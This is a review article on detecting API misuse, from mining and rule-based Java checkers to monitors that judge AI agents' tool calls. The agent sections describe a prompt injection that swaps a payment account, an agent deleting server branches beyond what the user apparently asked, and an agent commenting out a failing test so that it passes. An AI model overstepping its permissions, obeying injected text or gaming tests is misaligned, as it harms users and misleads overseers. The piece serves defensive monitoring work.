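# Pattern-based and intent-aware detection of API misuse, from human code to AI agents' tool calls

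## What misuse means for code and for agents

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a software library or online service offers to other programs, with rules for calling them. Programmers often break those rules, and for more than two decades researchers have been building tools that search code for these mistakes. Language models now act on computers by calling tools and APIs themselves, and whoever deploys them needs a way to decide whether to allow each call. In both settings, a checking program has to judge whether a call is acceptable. The answer sometimes depends on what somebody was trying to do, which the call may not show.

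### An iterator and a branch

A Java iterator is an object that hands out the elements of a collection one at a time. Its method next() returns an element, and hasNext() returns true as long as one is left. When none is left, next() throws a NoSuchElementException, according to Android Developers' *Iterator*, a reference page for programmers. An exception that no code handles will usually crash the program, so these two lines are risky:

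```java
Iterator<String> it = names.iterator();
String first = it.next();
```

If the list `names` is empty, the second line fails. The textbook remedy is to call hasNext() first.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) defines an API usage as a piece of code that uses an API to accomplish some task. Usage constraints are the rules that such code has to follow, such as calling two methods in a particular order, never dividing by zero, or releasing a file on every path through the program. A misuse is a usage that violates at least one of these constraints.

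A tool can look for violations using rules that an expert wrote, or it can learn from existing code that hasNext() nearly always comes before next() and report exceptions. Both kinds of tool are pattern-based checkers, meaning that they decide from the form of the calls alone. Either would flag the two lines above, and would often be right. But if the line before them reads `if (!names.isEmpty())`, the list has a first element and the call to next() is safe. Amann and colleagues counted 16 false alarms on code that checked isEmpty() or size() in this way before fetching the first element. The API requires that an element exist, and hasNext() is one of several ways to make sure of it. Some developers also leave the call unguarded on purpose, because if an empty list could only mean a bug elsewhere, an immediate crash may be better than carrying on with bad data.

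An agent is a language model run in a loop. As Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues describe it in *EPISTEME* (2026), the model receives a task, proposes a tool call, sees the result and decides what to do next. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, a command or an API. The harness is the program that runs the loop and executes the calls. Because no call runs until the harness executes it, the harness is a natural place to put a check. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. A monitor is a separate system that reads some or all of the trace and flags or blocks the agent's actions.

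Git, a system for tracking versions of code, lets programmers keep parallel lines of work called branches, which can exist on one person's machine, on a shared server, or on both. The command `git push origin --delete login-fix` removes the branch `login-fix` from the server. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out some by matching their names against a pattern, and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

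That command was valid Git. It would have been the right one if the user's team had agreed to remove those branches from the server.

### Three things people call misuse

The iterator crash and the lost branches are both "misuse" in ordinary speech, but they have little in common. The word has at least three senses in this literature.

In software engineering, code misuses an API when it breaks one of the API's rules, which is called a constraint violation. The rules come from the API, but the developer's intent often determines which ones apply to a given piece of code and whether a departure from common practice is a mistake.

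An unauthorized action is a tool call that may be valid in form but goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted. Whether a call is authorized depends on the user's intent and on any permissions that the user or the user's organisation has granted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund. The refund is allowed while the agent holds an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked it, even though the call, the amount and the recipient can be identical in both cases.

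Misuse can also mean harmful purpose, where the user, or someone who has hijacked the agent, wants a harmful result. AI safety researchers usually use the word this way. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses its work on misuse mainly on keeping dangerous capabilities away from malicious actors, and treats failures of the AI system's own aims separately, as misalignment.

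Each of these kinds of misuse can occur without the others. When a fraudster tells an agent to send a thousand phishing emails, the calls are valid and the user has fully authorized them, but the intent is malicious. An agent that passes a date in the wrong format only violates a constraint. The branch deletion may have been unauthorized, but it violated no constraint and nobody intended harm.

Security taxonomies tend to group different senses of misuse together. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes a category called "tool misuse and exploitation" in its list for agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarizes this category as including both ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs. A monitor should handle these differently, by asking the user about an ambiguous instruction but treating the material the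 agent has read as untrusted when a tool output has been manipulated.

Agents also add people and things whose intent might matter. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, meaning it understands the user's goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared branch as its own. It may fall for a prompt injection, in which it reads instructions planted in a file, web page or other material and follows them as if they came from the user. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue its own goal, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it published the list.

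An agent's intent helps explain what happened and what might happen next, but it does not make an action authorized. An agent that deletes a colleague's work while trying to be helpful has still deleted it, and Anthropic's classifier is meant to block the action whichever of the four reasons lies behind it. Sometimes, though, the intent itself is unclear. Bobadilla and colleagues write that "a tool call does not carry its intent" and imagine an agent whose task is to make a failing test suite pass. It uses `sed`, a command-line text editor, to comment out line 22 of the test file, and then runs the tests. The agent could be experimenting to find out what line 22 does, or it could be disabling a check that its code could not satisfy.

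An outsider's intent can also be hidden in a tool call that looks normal. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on authorization for agents, describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill to the recipient named in a particular file. While doing this, the agent reads a message from an attacker that supplies a different account. The agent then calls the expected payment tool, but with the attacker's account. A checker that looks only at which tool the agent called would not flag the call. To catch the attack, it would have to trace where the account number came from and check whether that source had any authority over the payment.

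### Counting the errors

A checker can raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable use, or it can miss an unacceptable one. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real misuses that it flags.

Work on agents often reports false-negative and false-positive rates instead of precision and recall. Anthropic, for example, gives the share of dangerous actions that its classifier lets through (the false-negative rate) and the share of benign actions that it blocks (the false-positive rate). The false-negative rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is easily confused with one minus precision, which is the share of alarms that are false, and mixing them up can make a checker look far better or worse than it is. If 10 of 10,000 calls are unacceptable, a checker that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 100 calls, has a recall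 of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision is 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be even lower if misuse were rarer.

Approving an action that nobody authorized can lose money or leak data. Rejecting an action that somebody did authorize holds up legitimate work. Jing and colleagues add that repeated false denials may lead users to disable the guardrail or grant the agent broader permissions, which leaves them with no protection.

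### The limit on judging from the call alone

Suppose a monitor receives 100 identical commands to delete a branch from the server, and no other information. The user wanted the deletion in 95 cases but not in the other 5. Because the commands are identical, the monitor cannot tell which deletions are unwanted. If it allows every command, it misses the 5 unwanted deletions. If it blocks every command, it catches all 5 but raises 95 false alarms, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

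In general, let p be the share of a call's occurrences that are misuses. A checker that sees only the call can flag it always, never, or at random with some probability q. Its error rate on that call is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

where the first term counts false alarms and the second counts misses. This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point lies at one end: p if the checker never flags, 1 − p if it always does. No checker of this kind can have an error rate below min(p, 1 − p). Randomness doesn't help either. A monitor that tossed a coin for each of the 100 deletes would make 50 errors on average.

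The bound is worst when p is one half. In *ResidualAuth*, a study of permissions that people can revoke, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) state that any predictor has an expected accuracy of 1/2 when two situations are equally likely, look identical and require opposite answers. Jing and colleagues built their test on the same principle. Each operation appears in two permitted and two forbidden contexts, so a reviewer that always approves or always blocks is wrong in half of them.

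A checker that lacks the user's intent can therefore block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user didn't. When Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the lowest miss rate of the variants tested but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The payment in *ToolFence* illustrates the opposite error, because a checker that looked only for the expected tool would allow it. Adjusting the checker's sensitivity doesn't solve the problem. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails on actions with and without the user's permission and found that settings that caught more unauthorized actions also flagged more harmless authorized ones.

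The bound counts misses and false alarms equally, but people rarely do. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, blocking all 100 deletes becomes the better policy once c exceeds 19, because 5 misses are then worse than 95 false alarms. Blocking them all may well be reasonable for commands that nobody can undo, but it only replaces misses with false alarms.

Could a cleverer analysis of the same command do better? No. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on the automatic improvement of agent harnesses, gives the general form of the result for deciding between two possible causes of some recorded evidence. The smallest achievable error is

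p* = Σ min{λP₁(x), (1 − λ)P₂(x)}

The sum runs over every possible body of evidence x. For a misuse checker, λ is the overall share of misuses, P₁(x) is the probability that a misuse looks like x, and P₂(x) is the probability that an acceptable use does. If a single delete command is the only possible x, the formula reduces to min(p, 1 − p). *VERSE* notes that re-reading the trace or running static analysis on it doesn't make the evidence any more useful for telling the two causes apart. Trying out a draft repair can help because it produces new evidence.

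Choi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about permissions. In their example, an agent has scheduled a data export when the organisation revokes its grant to the agent's manager. If the agent's permission came only through the manager, the export must stop. If the agent also held a separate grant, it may go ahead. Before the revocation, a list of who could do what looked the same in both cases, so no computation on that list can tell them apart, but looking up the ledger of who granted what to whom can.

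All of this describes the best possible checker for a given input, and real checkers usually fall short of it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing the input cannot improve an optimal classifier. They also show, for a simple model with two classes of data, that the right processing step improves a classifier trained on any finite, balanced sample, even though the step adds no information. Better program analysis is therefore well worth having, because it brings a checker closer to the best possible performance on its input, even though it cannot raise that limit.

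More context can lower the minimum number of errors. That context can simply be more code, as in the iterator example, where one more line was enough to tell whether the code was correct. For the delete commands, the obvious addition is the user's request. An intent-aware checker is one that uses evidence of what someone wanted, such as a request or a stated reason. Suppose 94 of the 100 deletes followed requests that named the remote branches, and 1 of those deletes was unwanted. The other 6 followed vague requests, and 4 of those were unwanted. The monitor can now allow the 94 and block the 6, which results in 1 miss and 2 false alarms, so the minimum falls from 5 errors to 3.

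Knowing the request does not always reduce errors. If 60 deletes followed explicit requests and 40 followed vague ones, and all 5 unwanted deletes were in the vague group, then blocking that group would also stop 35 wanted deletes. Allowing everything would still produce the fewest errors, at 5. Knowing the request helps when misses count for enough more than false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much, allowing all 100 deletes gives a weighted error of 50, while blocking only the 40 that followed a vague request gives 35.

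## Detectors that learn usage patterns from Java code

A program that checks ordinary source code has the code and perhaps some documentation, which may be incomplete, but no user request. Many detectors therefore learn usage constraints from existing code, a process called mining. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) notes in its review of the field that these detectors assume the way most code uses an API is valid.

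### From source code to a ranked list

*Detecting Object Usage Anomalies* (Wasylkowski, Zeller and Lindig, 2007) describes JADET, an early mining detector for Java. JADET starts by extracting usages. For each object that a method creates or receives, it finds which calls can come before which others on some path through the method and stores these orderings as pairs. A normal loop over an iterator produces hasNext ≺ next and next ≺ hasNext, where ≺ means "can come before". JADET does not use comments or data values after this step.

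JADET then looks for sets of pairs that occur together in many methods. The number of methods that contain the whole set is its support, s, and a set with enough support becomes a pattern. Wasylkowski and colleagues illustrate this with four small methods. All four call start() before stop(), and three of them also call lock() before unlock(). The pattern made of both pairs has a support of 3, and the fourth method deviates from it. The confidence in a deviation is s / (s + v), where v is the number of methods that deviate in the same way. In this example, the confidence is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. In practice, JADET reported a deviation only if the support exceeded 20, the confidence exceeded 90% and the method lacked at most two of the pattern's pairs, so it would not have reported this one.

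Most deviations that pass these thresholds are still harmless, so JADET ranks them by a score:

u × s / v

The score rises when many methods follow a pattern and few break it. The uniqueness factor u lowers the score of deviations that involve classes with many other deviations. JADET computes u as 1 divided by the largest number of reported deviations involving any one class in the pattern. This seemed necessary because of classes like Java's StringBuffer, which assembles text piece by piece. Most code appends a string to it at some point, so code that appends only a number looks odd even though it is correct.

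Wasylkowski and colleagues ran JADET on AspectJ, a compiler with about 36,000 methods, and inspected what it reported. Four of the top entries show how the score behaves:

| Rank | u | s | v | u × s / v | Verdict on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 697 | 1 | 174.25 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 696 | 1 | 174.00 | Odd but harmless |
| 5 | 1 | 59 | 3 | 19.67 | Three false alarms |
| 7 | 0.125 | 119 | 1 | 14.875 | Defect |

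JADET reported 790 violations in AspectJ, of which 694 were false alarms and only 2 were defects. Its ranking placed both defects in the top ten entries, which covered 15 violations.

The two highest entries are nearly the same piece of code. In simplified form, the defect looked like this:

```java
while (it.hasNext()) {
    Item item = it.next();
    return check(item);
}
return true;
```

The loop returns during its first pass, so it checks only one element when it should check them all. The loop in the second-ranked entry does the same, but harmlessly, because it looks for the retention policy of a Java annotation, and an annotation has at most one. The code did not document that fact, and the extracted call pairs could not contain it.

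### Four detectors and a hundred known misuses

Amann and colleagues surveyed twelve mining detectors and found that none of the original evaluations had measured recall. Measuring recall requires a list of confirmed misuses, so they built one, called MUBench. They found 90 misuses by reviewing more than 1,200 bug reports and surveying developers, and wrote another 10 based on studies of API documentation. Each of the 73 misuses from real projects comes with the change that fixed it.

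They classified every violation by the part of the code involved and by whether that part was missing or redundant. Missing conditions were the most common, with 48 cases. One example is reading a key from a map without checking that the map contains it. There were also 30 missing method calls, 10 cases of missing exception handling and 1 missing iteration. Redundant elements were rarer. In 13 cases the code made a call it should not have made, such as removing an item from a list while looping over it, which causes an exception on the next pass.

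This classification showed weaknesses in the detectors before anyone ran them. A typical mining detector looks for code that lacks part of a pattern, so it misses code that contains the whole pattern plus a harmful extra call. Of the twelve detectors, only one had a design that might catch redundant calls, and nobody had evaluated that ability. Only four could detect a missing null check, and only two could detect missing exception handling.

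Amann and colleagues could test only four of the twelve, since the others worked on other languages or formats or depended on a code-search service that Google had closed. Besides JADET, they tested TIKANGA, which extends JADET's pairs to richer statements about the order of calls, and GROUMINER, which represents a method as a graph of calls, branches and loops. DMMC, the simplest of the four, ignores order and compares the sets of methods that code calls on an object. If E usages make exactly the same calls as the code being checked and A usages make one more, DMMC gives the code a "strangeness" of 1 − E / (E + A) and reports it if that score is above 0.97. With one exact match and 40 near matches, the strangeness is 1 − 1/41, about 0.976, which is just above the threshold, so DMMC reports the code.

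The researchers ran three experiments:

- **Precision (Experiment P).** Each detector ran on five projects, and two researchers independently reviewed up to 20 of its top findings per project, 230 in all. They were lenient. If code failed to check the result of hasNext(), a report that the call itself was missing counted as correct.
- **Recall ceiling (Experiment RUB).** For each of 64 known misuses, the researchers gave the detector 50 copies of the corrected code. The detector then had all the examples it needed, so a miss had to come from the detector's own limitations.
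- **Recall in a realistic setting (Experiment R).** The detectors learned only from the project under test. The researchers looked for 53 misuses, made up of 39 from MUBench and 14 new ones that the detectors had found in Experiment P.

| Detector | Precision in top findings | Recall, realistic setting | Recall with correct examples supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADET | 10.3% (4 of 39) | 5.7% (3 of 53) | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
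| GROUMINER | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% (0 of 53) | 48.4% (31 of 64) |
| DMMC | 9.9% (8 of 81) | 20.8% (11 of 53) | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
| TIKANGA | 11.4% (5 of 44) | 13.2% (7 of 53) | 20.3% (13 of 64) |

Even the most precise detector was wrong in about eight of every nine findings. All the correct findings involved code that took an element from a collection without first checking that one existed.

The realistic recall figures are, if anything, too high, because 14 of the 53 misuses were included only because a detector had already found them. The four detectors together found 2 of the other 39, which came from MUBench. DMMC found both but ranked them 309th and 613th among its findings, where developers would be unlikely to look.

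GROUMINER found 48.4% of the misuses with examples of correct usage and none without them, which suggests that a single project often uses an API too rarely for a pattern to emerge. But a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the missed misuses, since all four detectors missed more than half even with 50 copies of the correct usage.

The study was limited to Java code, and it left out 26 of the 55 project versions in MUBench because they would not compile. The reviewers also knew which detector had produced each finding. Two of the paper's authors had helped to create GROUMINER, but it scored zero, so favouritism seems unlikely.

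### Where the errors came from

Amann and colleagues traced each of the 213 false alarms in the precision experiment to a cause.

The largest group, 73 alarms, concerned usages that were uncommon but valid. An entry in a Java map has a key and a value, and most code reads both. JADET and DMMC treated this pattern as a rule and reported code that read only one. Alarms like this about getter methods, which only return a stored value, made up 42 of the 73. Another 5 concerned code that added an item to a collection outside a loop, which is less common than adding items inside one.

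Errors in program analysis caused 51 of the false alarms. The call that the detector reported as missing was often there, but the detector had not connected it to the right object. This happened when code referred to one object by several names, chained several calls in one statement, or made the call in a helper method.

In 41 cases the code used a valid alternative. These include the 16 alarms on iterator code that checked isEmpty() or size(). Another 10 came from code that filled a collection all at once, whereas the pattern adds one element at a time.

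Another 26 alarms arose inside the code that implements a class. For example, one project's iterator wrapped two others, and its next() method called next() on an inner iterator without a check. This was safe because callers had to call the outer iterator's hasNext() first, which checked the inner ones. In 14 cases, the code kept two collections at the same length and checked only one. Amann and colleagues counted these as false alarms but thought a warning might still be justified, since a later change could make the lengths differ. Detector bugs produced 5 alarms, and the last 3 came from patterns that wrongly required a fixed number of calls, such as appending text exactly twice.

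They also examined 48 unexpected misses in the recall-ceiling experiment, which are misuses that a detector missed but should have caught given its design. GROUMINER, for example, should have caught 75% of the misuses but caught 48.4%.

Poor representation of the code explained 22 of the 48. DMMC and GROUMINER recorded methods by name only, so they could not distinguish getBytes(), which converts text to bytes using a default encoding, from the version that takes the encoding as an argument. None of the four recorded the values passed to a method, so they could not determine whether a program had set up a cipher (an object that encrypts or decrypts data) for decryption.

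In another 15 misses, the detectors failed to match a misuse to the relevant pattern. If code called two methods in the wrong order, JADET stored a reversed pair, found no overlap with the correct pair and treated the two pieces of code as unrelated. TIKANGA ignored code that differed from a pattern in more than two respects, so it missed code that failed to close a file writer, which differed in three. Weak program analysis caused 9 misses and a bug in DMMC caused 2.

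### MUDetect and later repairs

Several of the same researchers then tried to fix these faults one by one in a new detector, MUDetect, described in *Investigating Next Steps in Static API-Misuse Detection* (Amann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019). MUDetect turns each method into a graph of its calls, the data that flows between them, and the conditions, exceptions and locks that govern them. It drops getter calls from a pattern unless the code needs their results. It does not report code that breaks one pattern but fits an alternative it has also learned. It also skips calls that a class makes on itself or on its own fields.

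The researchers compared 34 ways of ranking MUDetect's findings. The best was s / v multiplied by a measure of how much the code overlaps with the pattern, which put 19 known misuses in the top 20 findings for their projects. Plain s / v, which is JADET's formula without the uniqueness factor, came second with 17. None of the ten best rankings used the uniqueness factor, but 11 of the 15 worst did. The factor may still have suited JADET, whose findings were different.

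To check that they had not merely tuned MUDetect to MUBench, MUDetect's developers added 107 misuses from another study, all with fixes that the affected projects had accepted. On the enlarged benchmark, MUDetect had a precision of 21.9%, against 8.8% for the next best detector, and a recall of 20.9%, against 10.7%. Its recall reached 72.5% when it was given examples of correct usage.

The bigger gain came from giving MUDetect more examples. When it learned from up to 50 other projects per API, its recall doubled to 42.2% and its precision rose to 33.0%, which supports the idea that single projects contain too little evidence. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that the precision figure may be somewhat inflated, because they supplied examples only for APIs with known misuses, which left fewer patterns that could trigger a false alarm.

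Uncommon usages still caused most of the false alarms, 84 of 114, when MUDetect learned from single projects. *Root Causes of MD's False Positives and False Negatives*, a supplement to the paper, describes seven alarms on code that read a number from a PDF file as an integer. Most code in that project read such numbers as decimals. The integer version occurred seven times, but MUDetect needed ten occurrences to accept a usage as a pattern.

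The paper reports that no false alarms from alternative patterns remained, partly because it classifies some of them as "uncommon usages". The supplement lists five such alarms on iterator code that checked size() or isEmpty(), the same alternative that had caused false alarms in the earlier detectors. MUDetect's filter only works for common alternatives, and this one was too rare in that project to form a pattern.

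One way around this is to also learn rules from the library code that implements an API. *Mining API Constraints from Library and Client to Detect API Misuses* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines constraints from that code with patterns from client code, the code that calls the API. If a library method throws an exception under some condition, its callers need to avoid that condition or handle the exception. For instance, Java's own code shows that an iterator's remove() method fails unless next() has run first. A detector that counts usages might never learn this rule, because few programs call remove().

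Library code can also show what a rule does not require. A program must call hasNext() before next(), but it does not have to call next() afterwards. MUDetect raised false alarms on code that called only hasNext(), and the combined detector did not.

On a version of MUBench with 223 misuses, Zeng and colleagues raised recall from MUDetect's 39.5% to 50.2% and precision from 30.6% to 41.7%. Recall was 39.5% with client code alone and 37.7% with library code alone, so each source helped catch many misuses that the other missed. In a manual check of sampled constraints from library code, all those about exceptions were correct, but only 68.7% of those about call order were.

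Lamothe, Li and Shang (2021), in *Assisting Example-based API Misuse Detection via Complementary Artificial Examples*, tried a fix that takes less effort. They automatically rewrote correct examples into equivalent forms, for instance by inverting a condition and swapping its two branches. On 50 projects this removed 55 false alarms, a small improvement given that MUDetect had reported 7,327 potential misuses in them. In a separate test on MUBench, it did not reduce recall.

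Nielebock (2025), in *API Misuses*, writes that detectors "currently suffer from high false positive rates", and reports better precision from a detector that learns from past corrections of misuses. Even the combined detector of Zeng and colleagues missed half of the known misuses. It could not find redundant elements, and it raised false alarms when the call it expected was in another method. It also could not recognise bad values, such as "AES" in a request for a cipher, which is a poor choice that the library accepts without an error. Hand-written rules for cryptographic APIs can specify such values.

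### How much ignoring intent explains

The causes that Amann and colleagues identified give only limited support to the idea that the detectors fail because they ignore what the developer was trying to do. Of the 213 false alarms, 99 came from weak program analysis, code inside a class, linked collections, rigid call counts or bugs. A detector could have avoided all 99 without knowing the developer's intent.

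Intent helps explain the 73 uncommon usages. A developer who reads only the key of a map entry, for example, presumably wants only the key. But a detector doesn't need to know this, just that the API never requires reading both the key and the value. Amann and colleagues accordingly blame the "naive assumption" that a deviation from the most frequent usage is a misuse. *An Empirical Study of API Misuses of Data-Centric Libraries* (2024) likewise attributes the low precision and recall of these tools to their reliance on frequent usages.

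The 41 valid alternatives are the cases most closely related to the developer's intent, since the category covers correct code that achieves the same result or a different one. But most of the paper's examples get the same result in a different way. A detector that encoded the actual constraint could accept both isEmpty() and hasNext() without modeling why the developer preferred one.

Lamothe and colleagues provide better evidence for the role of intent. They reviewed 384 of MUDetect's findings by hand and found that only 13 were clear misuses, while 108 were valid alternatives. In another 155 cases (40%), the code used the API for a different purpose than the examples MUDetect compared it with. A detector that could distinguish these purposes could have discarded those comparisons as irrelevant.

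But the reviewers worked out those purposes from the code, without asking any developers, so the information was available to a careful reader and MUDetect did not use it. The 40% may also not hold for the findings a developer would see, because the sample came from all of MUDetect's findings, not just the highest-ranked ones, and MUDetect had learned from one project at a time. In the remaining 108 cases the reviewers were unsure, sometimes because they could not tell a misuse from a specialised use. A statement from the developer might have settled some of these cases.

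MUBench cannot show how often such a statement would matter, because it contains only misuses that break a constraint. Suppose a developer means to delete expired accounts but loops over the active ones, calling hasNext() and next() in the correct order. The program deletes the wrong accounts without violating any rule of the iterator. MUBench excludes such errors, so missing them does not lower a detector's recall on it.

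JADET's top finding in AspectJ was arguably an error of this kind. The iterator's rules don't require a program to visit every element, and the loop was wrong only because of what the method was supposed to check. JADET flagged the loop because its form was rare, and it gave the harmless loop in second place almost the same score for the same reason.

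## Rule-based checkers for cryptographic APIs

Cryptographic APIs are hard for detectors that learn from common usage, because the common choice may be dangerous. For example, the cipher name "AES" on its own selects a mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext and so reveals patterns in the data. If most programs in a sample used "AES" alone, a mining detector would treat it as correct. Several checkers instead rely on rules handwritten by experts, who know which values and call sequences are safe.

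### Rules about calls and values

CogniCrypt is a checker for Java whose rules describe correct usage. Anything that departs from them counts as a misuse. Zhang, Kabir and colleagues, in *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, list five parts that every rule must have. A simplified rule for signing data would look like this:

| Part | What it contains | For a digital signature |
|---|---|---|
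| Objects | The items involved | An algorithm name, a private key, the data |
| Events | The relevant calls | getInstance, initSign, update, sign |
| Order | The permitted sequences | getInstance, then initSign, then update, then sign |
| Constraints | The permitted values | An algorithm from an approved list |
| Ensures | Guarantees that link one object to another | The key comes from a secure source |

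Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, give an example that breaks such a rule in three ways. In shortened form:

```java
Signature s = Signature.getInstance("SHA1WithRSA");
s.initSign(shortKey());
s.update(data);
return signedBytes;
```

The first line names an algorithm that depends on SHA-1, which is outdated and not on the approved list. The second passes a key that is too short to be secure. CogniCrypt can detect this only by tracing the key back to the method that made it. The code also never calls sign(), so it returns no signature. A mining detector might detect the missing call but probably not the bad algorithm name, since the detectors that Amann and colleagues tested did not record such values.

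CryptoGuard takes the opposite approach to CogniCrypt. Its 16 rules describe insecure usages, such as a constant encryption key or a broken hash function, and it accepts everything else (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018, *CRYPTOGUARD*). If a program requests an algorithm that is on neither tool's list, CogniCrypt will flag it and CryptoGuard will not.

CryptoGuard finds most violations by backward slicing. It starts at a parameter of a cryptographic call and collects the statements that affect the parameter's value, following the data through variables, object fields and the callers of the enclosing method. It reports a key that comes from a constant in the source code, because anyone who reads the code can learn the key.

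A simple version of this would report too much. For example, a program might look up its key in a settings file under the name "pass.key" and convert it to bytes using the text encoding "UTF-8". Both constants affect the result, but neither is the key. Rahaman and colleagues added five refinements that discard constants like these. For the eight rules that look for constants or other predictable values, the refinements cut the number of alerts by 76% in 46 Apache projects and by 80% in 6,181 Android apps. They also discard some real keys. On the team's own benchmark, CryptoGuard missed 11 misuses, all because of the refinements. In one case, a helper method converted a constant key into bytes, and CryptoGuard treated the constant as a label.

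Zhang and colleagues tested both tools on 149 cryptographic misuses from MUBench. CogniCrypt found 66% of them with 77% precision, and CryptoGuard found 49% with 100% precision. The mining detectors had much lower precision on MUBench as a whole. These results are only roughly comparable, because the sets of misuses differ and the rule-based tools only had to find violations of rules that experts had already worked out.

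### One call with two purposes

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. MD5 is an old hash function with known weaknesses. Attackers can construct two inputs that have the same MD5 hash, and they can buy tables for looking up the typical passwords behind MD5 hashes. Java programs usually request it through a class called MessageDigest:

```java
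byte[] hash(String text) throws Exception {
    MessageDigest md = MessageDigest.getInstance("MD5");
    return md.digest(text.getBytes("UTF-8"));
}
```

If a program stores `hash(password)` in its user table, a thief who steals the table can look up many of the passwords. Another program might call `hash(pageAddress)` to get a short file name for a cached web page. The address isn't secret, and the chance that two addresses will share a hash by accident is negligible. This second use is harmless as long as no attacker can choose the addresses and gain something by making two of them collide.

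Both tools would trace the argument of getInstance() to the constant "MD5" and report both programs. Each report would be correct in the sense that the code breaks the rule.

Real projects contain both kinds of use. Apache Ranger, which manages access to data, used MD5 to compute a salt from a password. A salt is a value that a program mixes with a password to make guessing harder, and it should be random. Rahaman and colleagues note that an attacker who obtained Ranger's salt might quickly recover the password. Apache Hadoop, a system for storing large data sets, uses MD5 to check that blocks of data are consistent. Its developers defended this use by saying that their setup does not assume an active attacker.

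Rahaman and colleagues reported a precision of 98.61% for CryptoGuard after reviewing 1,295 alerts in Apache projects by hand and confirming 1,277, including all 138 about broken hash functions. They checked whether the code broke a rule, so a harmless checksum that used a broken hash function would count as a correct finding. The developers of Apache Spark, a data-processing system, confirmed that their code used an insecure random number generator but said that the code was not critical to security. Rahaman and colleagues doubt that a tool could ever eliminate such alerts, because it would need in-depth knowledge of what each project does and considers critical.

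### Warnings that need no fix

Wickert and colleagues ran CogniCrypt on 936 open-source Java projects, mostly maintained by professionals. CogniCrypt reported at least one misuse in 185 (88%) of the 210 projects that used a cryptographic API, and 2,695 misuses in total.

They then drew a random sample of 157 reports. At least two of four researchers reviewed each report and resolved any disagreement by reading more of the code. The reviewers could not judge 31 reports, often because they could not find the supposed flaw near the location CogniCrypt gave. They classed 93 (74%) of the other 126 as true violations and 35 as false alarms, although these counts add up to 128. Mistakes in the rules caused 17 of the 35 false alarms. One rule misspelled the name of OAEP, a secure way of padding data before encryption, so CogniCrypt flagged programs that had spelled it correctly.

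The researchers also looked for what they call effective false positives, a term they take from earlier work by Sadowski and colleagues. An effective false positive is a report on which the developer will take no action. The code may well break the rule, but nothing needs fixing. They found three common kinds:

- **Uses unrelated to security.** There were 9 of these. In one, a machine-learning library called deeplearning4j used MD5 to check that an array had not changed while the program was running.
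- **Deliberate misuses in test code.** There were 13. SonarSource makes a checker of its own, and its test files contain insecure code so that the company can confirm that the checker finds it.
- **Passwords held as text.** In 22 reports, a program stored a secret in a Java String, which it cannot wipe from memory. Some of these may be effective false positives, because another API hands over the password as a String and the developer has no easy alternative.

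Nine out of 126 is only 7%, but uses unrelated to security made up 22.86% of the sampled reports about MessageDigest. That must be 8 of 35 reports, since there were only nine such uses in all. With so few reports, the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 39%.

Knowing what the developer wanted would help with the first two kinds. A checker would need to know what the hash was for, or that the developer had written the insecure code on purpose. Simple clues can fail. For example, skipping every file with "test" in its name would be unreliable for SonarSource, whose test files did not follow the usual naming scheme.

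The projects' maintainers were even less likely to see a problem. Wickert and colleagues reported 55 confirmed violations without revealing which they considered harmless, and received feedback on 22. One project fixed its code, while 15 regarded the report as an effective false positive. Some replied that they used MD5 only to generate test data, and others said the usage was secure in their setting.

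Zhang and colleagues got similar answers. They used five tools to scan Apache projects, removed the false alarms by hand and sent developers 57 reports. Developers rejected 30, agreed with 17 and fixed 9. In 16 of the rejections, developers said the code had nothing to do with security, and in 10 they said it was outdated or only for testing. In the other 4, they doubted the problem and wanted to see a working attack.

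The answers depended heavily on the API. Developers agreed with 5 of the 7 reports about ciphers but rejected 6 of the 7 about MessageDigest. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because programs usually encrypt data to keep it secret but compute hashes for many reasons. In the same study's test on MUBench, CryptoGuard had 100% precision on MessageDigest misuses, so a checker can apparently be right about the rule nearly every time and still have developers reject most of its hash warnings.

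### Watching the program run

CogniCrypt and CryptoGuard analyze code statically, without running it. Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2020) built *CRYLOGGER* to analyze Java and Android programs while they run. A modified version of the Java cryptographic library records the values that an app passes to it, and a separate program then checks the log against 26 rules. To find constant keys, for example, CRYLOGGER runs the app twice and looks for keys that appear in both logs.

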